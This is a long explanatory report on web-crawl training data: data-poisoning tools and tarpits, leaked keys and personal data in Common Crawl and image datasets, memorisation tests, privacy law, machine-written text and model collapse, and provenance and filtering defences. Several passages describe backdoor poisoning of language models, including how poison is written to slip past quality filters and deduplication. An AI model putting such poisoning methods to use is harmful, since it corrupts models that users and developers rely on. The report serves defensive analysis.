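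The best evidence on these tools comes from Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Among 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, they found 3,312 that described some action against AI. Only 151 of these, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning, though the researchers counted most posts about Nightshade under image tools. Few people seem to be running Poison Fountain, though many discuss it, and its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its own Reddit community.

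### What reached Common Crawl

Zhang and colleagues looked for web addresses where, according to Reddit users, one of these tools was running. They found eight and searched Common Crawl for each, checking the stored pages themselves, because a site can appear in the archive without any of its generated text. Three of the eight had supplied such text to the crawls of January to June 2026:

| Source | Distinct documents |
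|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |
| Total | 564 |

Six crawls the size of November's would hold about 13 billion pages, so the 564 documents are roughly one in 23 million. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. Zhang and colleagues left these sites out of the count because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed them.

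The tools' developers ran all three sources themselves. The only independently run Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in Common Crawl. Another address failed because it blocked AI crawlers, and another because it assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without the text. The study therefore shows that this material can reach a public archive, but gives little idea of how much ordinary site owners have contributed.

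Getting this text from the archive into a training set is harder. The researchers searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. It includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". All the words on the page are English, and FineWeb's language filter had given it a 98.5% probability of being in English.

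### Filters that judge form

Three researchers read 322 of Poison Fountain's documents to find out how often its output is wrong. They found a defect in 109 of the 164 code samples (66.5%) and 110 of the 158 texts (69.6%). Much of the code used real programming tools incorrectly or had its logic backwards. One sample wrote an empty value when there was data to save and tried to save the data when there was none.

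Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger set of the code through the filters for the StarCoder2 models, which kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed the filters, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion of bad code.

However, StarCoder2's builders took their code from public repositories, not from web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach those filters only if somebody uploaded it to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already automates such uploads.

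The results for text varied much more. This table gives the share of documents that passed each complete pipeline:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

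FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, most of which is in the style of technical documentation, but it removed an even larger share of genuine documentation (bottom row). The rule responsible for most of the removals checks how many words contain letters, and it would have treated a correct manual the same way.

Whether tarpit text passed filtering depended just as much on its appearance. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the format of the blogger's tarpit and filled it with their own Markov text. A trivial formatting change raised the share that passed FineWeb's pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text was as meaningless as before. DCLM's pipeline rejected all of the text in both versions, but it is so strict that it also rejected nearly 99% of a sample from FineWeb.

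The filters remove spam, menus and broken text with little computation. A page's appearance is a reasonable guide for that purpose, but not for detecting false text that somebody has deliberately written in a respectable format. There is no easy automatic replacement. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human readers, and all six agreed with the humans much less than the humans agreed with one another. Stronger models would probably do better, but running one over trillions of tokens is expensive.

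### Whether any model has changed

Nobody has shown that a tarpit or Poison Fountain has changed a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output. Crawlers have collected the output, and a page of it is in a public training set, but a model can train on one meaningless page without noticeable effect.

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three academics at Monash University, suggests that it would not take much more, citing the finding that 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model. But those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated errors and no common trigger is known. They are more likely to act as ordinary bad data, whose effect depends on its share of the training set, and that share is tiny.

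Some of the output might be useful to a model, since the readers found nothing wrong with about a third of the code, and genuine code on the web also has plenty of bugs. So far, the tools have got text into archives but have had little effect beyond that. This could change if thousands of busy sites used them, because C4's filters let half of the text through.

### The case for doing it

Owners who use these tools can make a fairly strong argument. They never invited the crawler, and no rule requires them to send every visitor the same page. If they also use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch the false pages, only operators who ignore that request will get the false text.

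*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, works this way. It hides the links from human readers, marks them as links crawlers should not follow, and adds the false pages to robots.txt unless the forum's owner turns that setting off. A company that trained on those pages would have little reason to complain.

Common Crawl's crawler does obey robots.txt, but this gave it no protection from these pages. All 564 documents found in Common Crawl came from addresses that their owners had left open to the crawler. The Nepenthes site's robots.txt excluded only its download folders, so crawlers were allowed into the maze. Poison Fountain's feed answers every request with generated text, even a request for robots.txt, so a crawler that looks for the rules finds none.

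These traps can also catch search engine crawlers. Google's mobile crawler fetched 5.5 million pages from Silvers's invented company. Nepenthes doesn't distinguish search engine crawlers from AI crawlers, and OSnews warns that a site using it will disappear from search results. The cook's bean post would then be hidden from people searching for it as well as from AI companies. Cloudflare avoids the problem by showing its maze only to suspected scrapers and exempting crawlers it has verified, which is easier for a company that sees so much of the web's traffic than for a blogger.

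An archive's crawler caught in a maze fills its storage with babble and may miss the real site. Researchers who build open models are also more exposed than the companies most protesters have in mind, because they depend heavily on Common Crawl and ready-made datasets such as FineWeb. A large company can afford more filtering and can buy text elsewhere.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a similar point about systems in hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. It gives no example, and tarpit text seems unlikely to end up in a hospital's own records. The concern is more plausible if the system is built on a model trained on the open web.

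Users bear the rest of the risk. If the cook gives crawlers a version of the bean post that says kidney beans need only a few minutes in warm water, a chatbot could repeat the advice. Undercooked kidney beans can make people ill, and those who followed the advice would probably be people who don't work for an AI company. A maze of obvious nonsense is much less dangerous to users than a plausible mistake like this. The Monash academics, who are otherwise sympathetic to poisoning, accept that people trust AI systems too much and that poisoning could add to the harm it is meant to protest.

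False text can also mislead users without changing a model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group of Reddit users got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim probably came from pages retrieved for the search, not from the model's training data.

### Self-defence or attack

Planting text to change a model is data poisoning even when a site owner does it to protect a recipe. But the motive affects whether the act is justified, and the tools differ in this respect.

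AI Labyrinth is close to pure self-defence, since its text is true and it is meant to keep scrapers away from the real pages. Glaze is too, because it interferes only with attempts to copy the artist who used it. Nightshade goes further because it makes a model worse even for people who have copied nobody, though its users can reply that the developer could have avoided this by leaving their pictures alone. Nepenthes can be used for defence or attack. Its author suggests using it to hide a site's real content or, for people with bandwidth to spare, to fill AI companies' disks with rubbish.

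Poison Fountain is harder to justify as self-defence. An owner who wants to protect the bean post can send crawlers an error message or a decoy with accurate text. A false decoy protects the post no better and also damages the model, which the project's founders say is their aim.

Site owners who poison crawlers' data might call it protest. The Monash academics compare poisoning to civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls thought could help to stabilise a just constitution even though it breaks the law. But Rawls had in mind people who act openly and accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain advertises its purpose, but its documents work only if nobody recognises them as poisoned. It is also unclear whether poisoning breaks the law, though the academics think American or British computer-misuse laws might apply.

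MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) observed that scattered individual acts do little to change technology companies' behaviour, but suggested that millions of people acting together might have the leverage to make demands. Strikers have leverage partly because they can offer to go back to work. Site owners who publish false text in protest could offer to stop if a company agreed to their terms, but they could not recall the pages already in Common Crawl.

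An owner who joins Poison Fountain also gives up control over what the site serves. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each changed the feed without any action by site owners. The developer could replace the programming errors with a backdoor in the same way, and crawlers would collect it from the sites of owners who only meant to protest.

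## Passwords, personal data and machine-written text in web crawls

Crawlers can also copy material that nobody planted to influence a model. People leave passwords in their websites' code, post CVs with their home addresses, and publish articles written by chatbots.

Suppose the reader who commented on the bean post added a phone number, hoping to hear from other cooks in the mountains. A headline announcing that AI companies "have" the number could mean four different things:

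| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The number is in the crawl | Somebody finds it in the stored pages |
| The number is in a training set | Somebody finds it in the corpus that remains after filtering |
| A model has memorised the number | The model gives it a much higher probability than similar numbers it never saw |
| A model will output the number | It appears in the model's answers after a realistic number of attempts |

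Finding the number in the crawl is weak evidence for the other claims, because filters discard most pages. For example, Zhang and colleagues found 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they checked, but only one had reached FineWeb. An answer containing the number does not prove that the model memorised it either, because a chatbot with web search may have just fetched the bean post.

### Working keys in Common Crawl

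Truffle Security, a company that looks for exposed passwords, found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl's archive for December 2024. When the company announced this in February 2025, it instead said they were in DeepSeek's training data. Most were API keys, which programs use as passwords for other companies' services, such as one that sends email.

*Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security searched the archive, which held 2.67 billion pages, or 400 terabytes, in 90,000 files. Twenty servers worked through the files one at a time, running the company's free scanner, TruffleHog, on each. The scanner picks out strings that look like keys, then tries each one with the service it seems to belong to. Truffle Security counted a key only if the service accepted it, which excluded expired keys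 and made-up examples.

The scanner found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the archive, and 63% of the keys and passwords were on more than one page. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. It belonged to WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is. Some of the repetition came from software firms that had used the same key on many clients' sites. The most common kind of key was for the email service Mailchimp, with nearly 1,500 different keys found. A criminal could use one to send fraudulent emails in the owner's name or copy the owner's mailing list.

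The scan shows that the keys were in the crawl, but nobody outside DeepSeek can search its training set to see how many ended up there. Most probably did not, because Leon found them mainly in the pages' HTML and JavaScript code, which text extraction normally removes. A key printed in the visible text of a programming tutorial would be more likely to remain.

Leon also suggests that such pages teach models to write insecure code, with keys typed directly into the program. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an AI director at a car-software company who said that models trained on exposed keys come to treat this as common practice. This is plausible, because models pick up coding habits from examples, and Leon makes the fair point that an expired or invented key teaches the same habit as a working one. But Truffle Security did not train a model, and Leon accepts that other training data,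 later training and the user's prompt all affect the code a model writes. Tutorials and public code repositories seem a more likely source of the habit than scripts that most pipelines discard. A proper test would train two models on the same code, with one copy changed so that every program reads its keys from secure storage, and compare the code they write.

The keys were already public before Common Crawl copied them, since anyone could read them in the page's source code. The archive makes them easier to find in bulk and keeps them after the owner removes them from the page. If the cook had left a Mailchimp key in the blog's newsletter form, deleting it today would not remove it from the December 2024 archive or from anyone's download, and the key would still give access to the account. The cook would have to cancel the key with Mailchimp, which would make every copy useless, and keep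 its replacement on the server, where visitors cannot see it.

Truffle Security contacted the services whose customers were most affected and helped them cancel or replace several thousand keys. It did not try to write to 12,000 site owners, many of whom would have taken the message for spam.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Some passages become so probable that the model can reproduce them word for word, even though it does not store its training set as files. Researchers call this memorisation.

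The usual test for memorization takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Some studies use much shorter passages, which can mislead because a good model can often finish a sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a published method that searches for prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the developer had finished training the model.

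Their remedy is to run the same test on text the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the Allen Institute had used to train its OLMo 2 model and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

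A random key hardly needs a control for guessing, because a key of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values. If a model without web access produced a real key that was not in its prompt, it could not plausibly have guessed it.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books from its training data with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book, excluding older material quoted there. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

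Most of these memorised passages would never appear in an answer. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a small probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of getting the passage at least once. Some of the memorised passages had probabilities around 10⁻²¹, so at a thousand attempts a second, reaching a 95% chance of getting such a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, Cooper and colleagues could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

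### Why repetition matters

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's parameters shift slightly to make that passage more probable. One appearance among trillions of tokens usually has little effect, but the effects of hundreds of copies add up. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier measurements showing that memorisation increases with the number of repetitions, model size and the amount of preceding text in the prompt.

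The size of the rest of the corpus also affects how easily text can be recovered from a model. *Hubble* (2025) describes eight models built to study this, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, one model had extra passages inserted in its training data and one did not. The same inserted text was harder to recover from models trained on the larger corpus, an effect the researchers call dilution. By contrast, extra clean text hardly weakened a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

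The WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times, so a model was far more likely to memorise it than a key on a single page, provided it got through text extraction. Removing duplicate pages might not have helped, because the pages containing the key may all have been different. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens probably did not memorise the phone number under the bean post if it appeared only once, but nobody could guarantee that.

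In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages of books from commercial models made by four companies. They extracted nearly all of a few books, but most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and the companies have since released newer models that may leak more or less. The study is good evidence that the safeguards on commercial chatbots can fail. But famous books are close to a worst case because they are repeated and quoted all over the web, so the results are a poor guide to how likely a chatbot is to give out one person's phone number.

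### Personal data in a set of images

The most thorough audit of personal data in a web-scraped dataset examined DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023. The dataset lists the web addresses and captions of 12.8 billion images from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022. By 2025, people had downloaded it or its smaller versions more than two million times. Its builders warned that it probably contained sensitive data and supplied a download tool that blurs faces by default.

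In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to find likely personal data, then checked the results themselves because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and social security numbers, as well as children's names, faces and health conditions. Some photographs contained hidden data that gave the owner's full name and the exact place where the picture was taken.

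The researchers estimated the number of CVs in the full collection from a sample. A search for words such as "resume" produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that did not look fake. The researchers then searched for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168 real people. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the full collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English words and some people have no public profile to match.

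Many of these CVs listed a home address or a date of birth, and a few mentioned a disability or a criminal record. Some contained other people's data, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children. The applicants may well have uploaded the CVs themselves to find work. But 20 of the 168 were duplicates on image-hosting sites, where the applicant might not know to look for them.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces in CommonPool. CommonPool contains only links to pictures, so a deleted picture drops out of later downloads. About a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked.

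The audit shows that a training set contains personal data, which Truffle Security's scan could not show. The audit does not identify any commercial model trained on CommonPool, or any person whose details a model has revealed.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

An earlier collection of the same kind, LAION-5B, listed about 5 billion images from Common Crawl. Its builders intended it for research and advised against using it in finished products without careful checks, but the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained those models on parts of it.

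In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links that Thiel and others had detected.

The dataset contained only web addresses, but anyone who ran the standard download tool would have fetched the pictures too. Possessing such images is a serious crime in most countries, even for someone who has not looked at them. Copying them immediately harms the victims and puts the developer at legal risk, whereas the main concern with passwords and CVs is what a model might later reveal.

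The new version could not remove copies people had already downloaded or change models that companies had already trained. LAION had also been slow to accept responsibility for what its list linked to. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their medical records through the dataset, one of its creators replied that the site hosting the pictures was responsible.

### What privacy law requires of scrapers

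The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including public information such as a phone number on an open web page. It can also apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor them.

According to Hong and colleagues, this means that a developer needs a legal basis for using scraped data. Consent is one, but developers can't ask millions of strangers for it, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they need the data and that their interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. They must collect no more than the purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to copy everything now and choose later. They must also tell people what they are doing and respond to requests for access or deletion.

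Stricter rules protect data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters. A developer may use such data if the person has "manifestly" made it public, but this covers only what people deliberately published about themselves. A CV that mentions its author's disability might qualify if the author posted it openly, but not if a recruiter did.

Memorisation can also affect whether the GDPR applies to a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a developer can treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it is insignificant. The Board does not accept that every model trained on personal data meets this test, so a developer who claims a model is anonymous needs evidence of the kind that Cooper and colleagues collect.

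American state laws are much more lenient about public data. California's law covers companies that have more than $25 million in revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It exempts information that a company reasonably believes the person made public, which would probably include the commenter's phone number. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and applies to many nonprofits, but it has a similar exemption. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should narrow these exemptions, because a person who posts a CV for employers has not agreed to its use in training.

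### What it requires of the sites

In August 2023 twelve privacy regulators, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, said in a joint statement that social media companies and other site operators must protect users' data from unlawful scraping. They suggested limiting how many profiles one account can visit, monitoring for unusual activity, and blocking IP addresses that show bot-like activity. They also said that a mass-scraping incident may count as a data breach that the site has to report.

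Regulators have fined both companies that scraped personal data and companies whose sites were scraped. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database. In November 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million after scrapers used Facebook's contact-finding tools to collect details of about 533 million users, including many phone numbers. The regulator held Meta responsible for designing tools that made the scraping possible, although Meta had not published the collection itself. Such fines give large sites a reason to restrict scraping even if they don't object to AI training.

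### How much of the web machines have written

The amount of machine-written text in web crawls has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two 2026 studies measured it in Common Crawl with the same free detector, Open Pangram, but got very different results.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of pages in all languages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. For pages only in English, their figure was 32.8%:

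| Pages | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues (English only) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8% | 10% |
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Part of the difference comes from what each group counted. Bestvater and colleagues reported the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. To measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing, they ran it on crawls from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages in those crawls, compared with about 1% in the Pew study's early samples. Visokay and colleagues therefore seem to have used a more sensitive setting, which would also catch more pages that AI had only edited. They then adjusted their estimate upwards to account for machine-written pages that the detector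 had missed.

These corrections are sensible, but some are large. The detector flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, and it detected only 36% of AI text in a test set without English, so the estimates for other languages are less reliable. Both studies found that the share of machine-written text is rising and that commercial sites have far more of it than university or government sites.

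Signs of AI writing are more common among new pages, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Among pages that the Pew study could date to after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed such signs. Pew Research Center notes that another group, using Internet Archive data, found the same percentage for newly published websites.

Visokay and colleagues also found that the increase was concentrated on sites with few important links, such as those of small businesses. By August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected domains and 11.6% of pages from the best-connected ones. All these figures describe the crawl, and the share in a training set could be lower if a developer favours well-known sites, or higher if its quality filter selects for fluent prose.

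### The fear of model collapse

If models are trained on text that earlier models wrote, mistakes might build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this worry widely known as model collapse.

Rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose one cooking page in 1,000 mentions that beans take longer to cook in the mountains, and a model reproduces that rate exactly when it writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those pages, the advice is gone, and no later generation can get it back. Common advice lasts much longer, so the range of what the models learn gradually narrows.

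To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

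That second result received less attention than the jackrabbit example, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, focused on it. They argued that new text on the real web accumulates alongside old text rather than replacing it. They trained successive generations of small models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on the original kind of story rose. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

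They also proved why this happens in a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When each generation replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times that of the first. When the data accumulate, each new generation forms a smaller part of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of its number:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

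The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, however many generations follow.

The largest language model in the experiments had only 125 million parameters. The test showed that keeping the original stories helps, but OpenAI's models wrote those stories, so the benefit of keeping human data is an inference. In another test, on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

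### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Researchers have since disagreed partly about what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. Two groups even disagreed about the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other denied it because the rise had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the reply to Shumailov's group, conclude that the most dramatic predictions depend on the assumption that developers throw away all their older data. They still consider the loss of rare content a real danger.

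Other researchers are more worried. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the bound of 1.64, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model could beat its predecessor and still count as collapsed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and cites work showing that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping models stable.

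The largest practical test comes from Meta. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbook-style material written from scratch had notably higher error, and mixtures that included this material showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

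Kang and colleagues tested a single generation, using synthetic text they had deliberately chosen. The machine-written pages in a crawl, by contrast, include advertising, careless summaries and invented facts that no developer asked for. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains large models on successive real crawls with and without such pages. Models have kept improving as the share of AI text has grown, which is evidence against a sudden collapse, but developers have also improved their filters and training methods over the same years.

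Common Crawl's archives from before 2022 contain hardly any text from language models, so developers can keep them as a large stock of human writing without checking each page. The archives don't cover anything newer. If a new pressure cooker comes out next spring, for example, machines may write many of its reviews from the start, and there will be no older human reviews to mix in.

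## Provenance and filtering: what model developers and buyers can check

A developer who wants Common Crawl's 2021 archives for their human writing has to know that the files really date from 2021 and that nobody has changed them since. The record that shows this is the data's provenance. People often treat provenance as something that data either has or lacks, but it answers four separate questions, and a record can answer one well and another hardly at all. For the cook's bean post, as Common Crawl stored it, the answers would look like this:

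| Question | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which source did it come from? | the page's address | who wrote the comment under the post |
| When did somebody collect it? | the time of the crawler's request | when the comment appeared |
| Under what terms? | the blog's robots.txt from that crawl | whether the cook or the commenter agreed to training |
| Has it changed since? | a hash of the stored page | whether anyone altered the page before that day |

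A matching hash proves only that a file still contains what the server sent when the page was crawled, but the hash is the check people are most likely to mistake for a sign of safety. Suppose Beanmaster's marketers post their comment on Monday, Common Crawl copies the page on Tuesday, and the cook deletes the comment on Wednesday. A developer who downloads the archive a year later and recomputes the hash will get a match, even though the file contains the planted comment. If the developer instead compared the live page with Tuesday's hash, the check would fail, and the developer would throw away the clean version.

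A digital signature also doesn't show whether the signed content is true, as with the health ministry's misprinted leaflet. Neither do content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or video that describe its origin and edits.

### What the security agencies ask for

The most detailed official advice is the May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners. It asks developers to keep provenance records in an append-only ledger, a database that people can add to but not edit. The usual way to build one is to have each entry's hash cover the hash of the entry before it:

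h₅ = H(entry 5, h₄)

If an insider secretly edits entry 3, h₃ changes and every later hash stops matching. The insider could recompute them all, so the ledger also needs signatures that no single person can forge. When a developer crops a picture or rephrases a page, the new version becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails.

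A ledger protects data that the developer already holds, but the agencies offer much less for pages taken straight from the open web. They call filtering training data at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data themselves not to use it until there is some better way to establish trust.

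One suggested method, consensus, is for a developer to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This should work well against an attacker who buys a single expired domain. It would work badly for comments, because Beanmaster's marketers can post the same claim on thousands of blogs, and the Pravda network already republishes its stories on about 150 sites. It would also discard the remark about cooking beans in the mountains if only one reader made it.

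The agencies also recommend adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Experiments published later in 2025 by Souly and colleagues suggest that this doesn't work well against backdoors, since about 20 times as much clean text made little difference. It may still help against planted preferences.

Finally, the NSA guidance tells buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A developer who has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign this certificate, because it covers only what the developer knows about. Buyers would learn more if developers followed another of the agencies' suggestions and described their filters, with test results showing how well those filters work.

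### Defences in the order the data flows

No single check covers everything, so developers combine several:

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | sites known for spam, piracy or propaganda | planted comments on good sites | lost coverage |
| Keeping copies or hashes | content that changes after collection | content that was bad from the start | storage, or discarded data |
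| Delaying or randomising snapshots | false edits that volunteers soon undo | subtle edits that nobody notices | older text |
| Scanning for secrets and personal data | keys and numbers in a recognisable format | private facts in ordinary sentences | false alarms |
| Removing duplicates | repeated text, which models memorise most | the same claim in new words | some computing |
| Quality filters | spam and broken text | well-written falsehoods | harmless text in unusual styles |
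| Rewriting | strange strings and many triggers | plain false claims | running a model over every page |
| Searching the corpus | whatever the searcher thinks of | everything else | storage larger than the corpus |
| Testing for backdoors | triggers that resemble normal use | secret triggers | staff time, with no clear point to stop |
| Limiting the agent | dangerous actions, whatever the cause | bad advice | a less useful agent |

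Developers choose sources mostly by domain name, which works against a propaganda network with its own websites. But the cook's blog is a good source with one bad comment, and with a list of domains, developers can only keep or drop the whole blog.

Keeping a copy of each file protects against expired domains, but it takes storage and may cause copyright trouble. Hashes take far less storage, but even a harmless change to a file makes the check fail. A developer who strictly enforced hashes on LAION-400M would have lost nearly half the pictures within nine months, mostly because of harmless changes. Software that tolerates small differences would keep most of those pictures, but it would also let an attacker make small changes to them.

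A snapshot of a source that volunteers correct, such as Wikipedia, can capture a false edit before they undo it. The NSA guidance repeats Carlini and colleagues' advice to copy articles in random order or allow time for review before edits enter the snapshot. If copying the encyclopedia in random order takes ten days and volunteers undo a false edit after an hour, each edit has about a 1 in 240 chance of being captured. Neither measure helps if the volunteers believe the edit.

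Ordinary web pages have no such volunteers, though many blogs have moderators. A developer could get some of the benefit by keeping only comments that still appear in a later crawl. This would remove spam that moderators deleted between crawls, but also every comment on a page that the crawler never revisited.

### Scanning for secrets and personal data

A developer cleaning a training set can use the kind of scanner that Truffle Security ran on Common Crawl and replace anything that looks like a key, without testing whether it works. Personal data is harder to find, because a description like "my neighbour with the limp" has no format to search for. The NSA guidance recommends masking, which means replacing real details with realistic invented ones, so that a model can still learn what an address looks like.

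The agencies also list differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the model. It adds random noise so that including a document multiplies the probability of any possible result by at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, one page containing a phone number could make any given result at most about 11% more likely.

The same guarantee gives no useful protection against a poisoning campaign, because for 250 documents the limit becomes a factor of e^(250 × 0.1), or about 72 billion. The noise also makes the model less accurate and the training more expensive.

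### Poison that is hard to filter

Filters and duplicate removal work best when poisoned documents look odd or alike. Hu and colleagues designed theirs to look ordinary and varied. They had a language model write documents on 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, in up to 50 styles such as forum answers, changelogs and manual pages. That allows up to 500,000 combinations of topic and style, so a tool that looks for repeated text would find little to remove.

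The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example as a note that a certain folder now requires a certain installation command. The prose version worked better in most of the tests, and it lacks the conversation markers that a filter could look for.

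Rephrasing might not remove it either. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing usually kept ordinary claims, and a rephrasing model would treat a stated rule as one, though nobody seems to have tested this. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its builders had filtered it, so their results don't show how many would have passed the filters.

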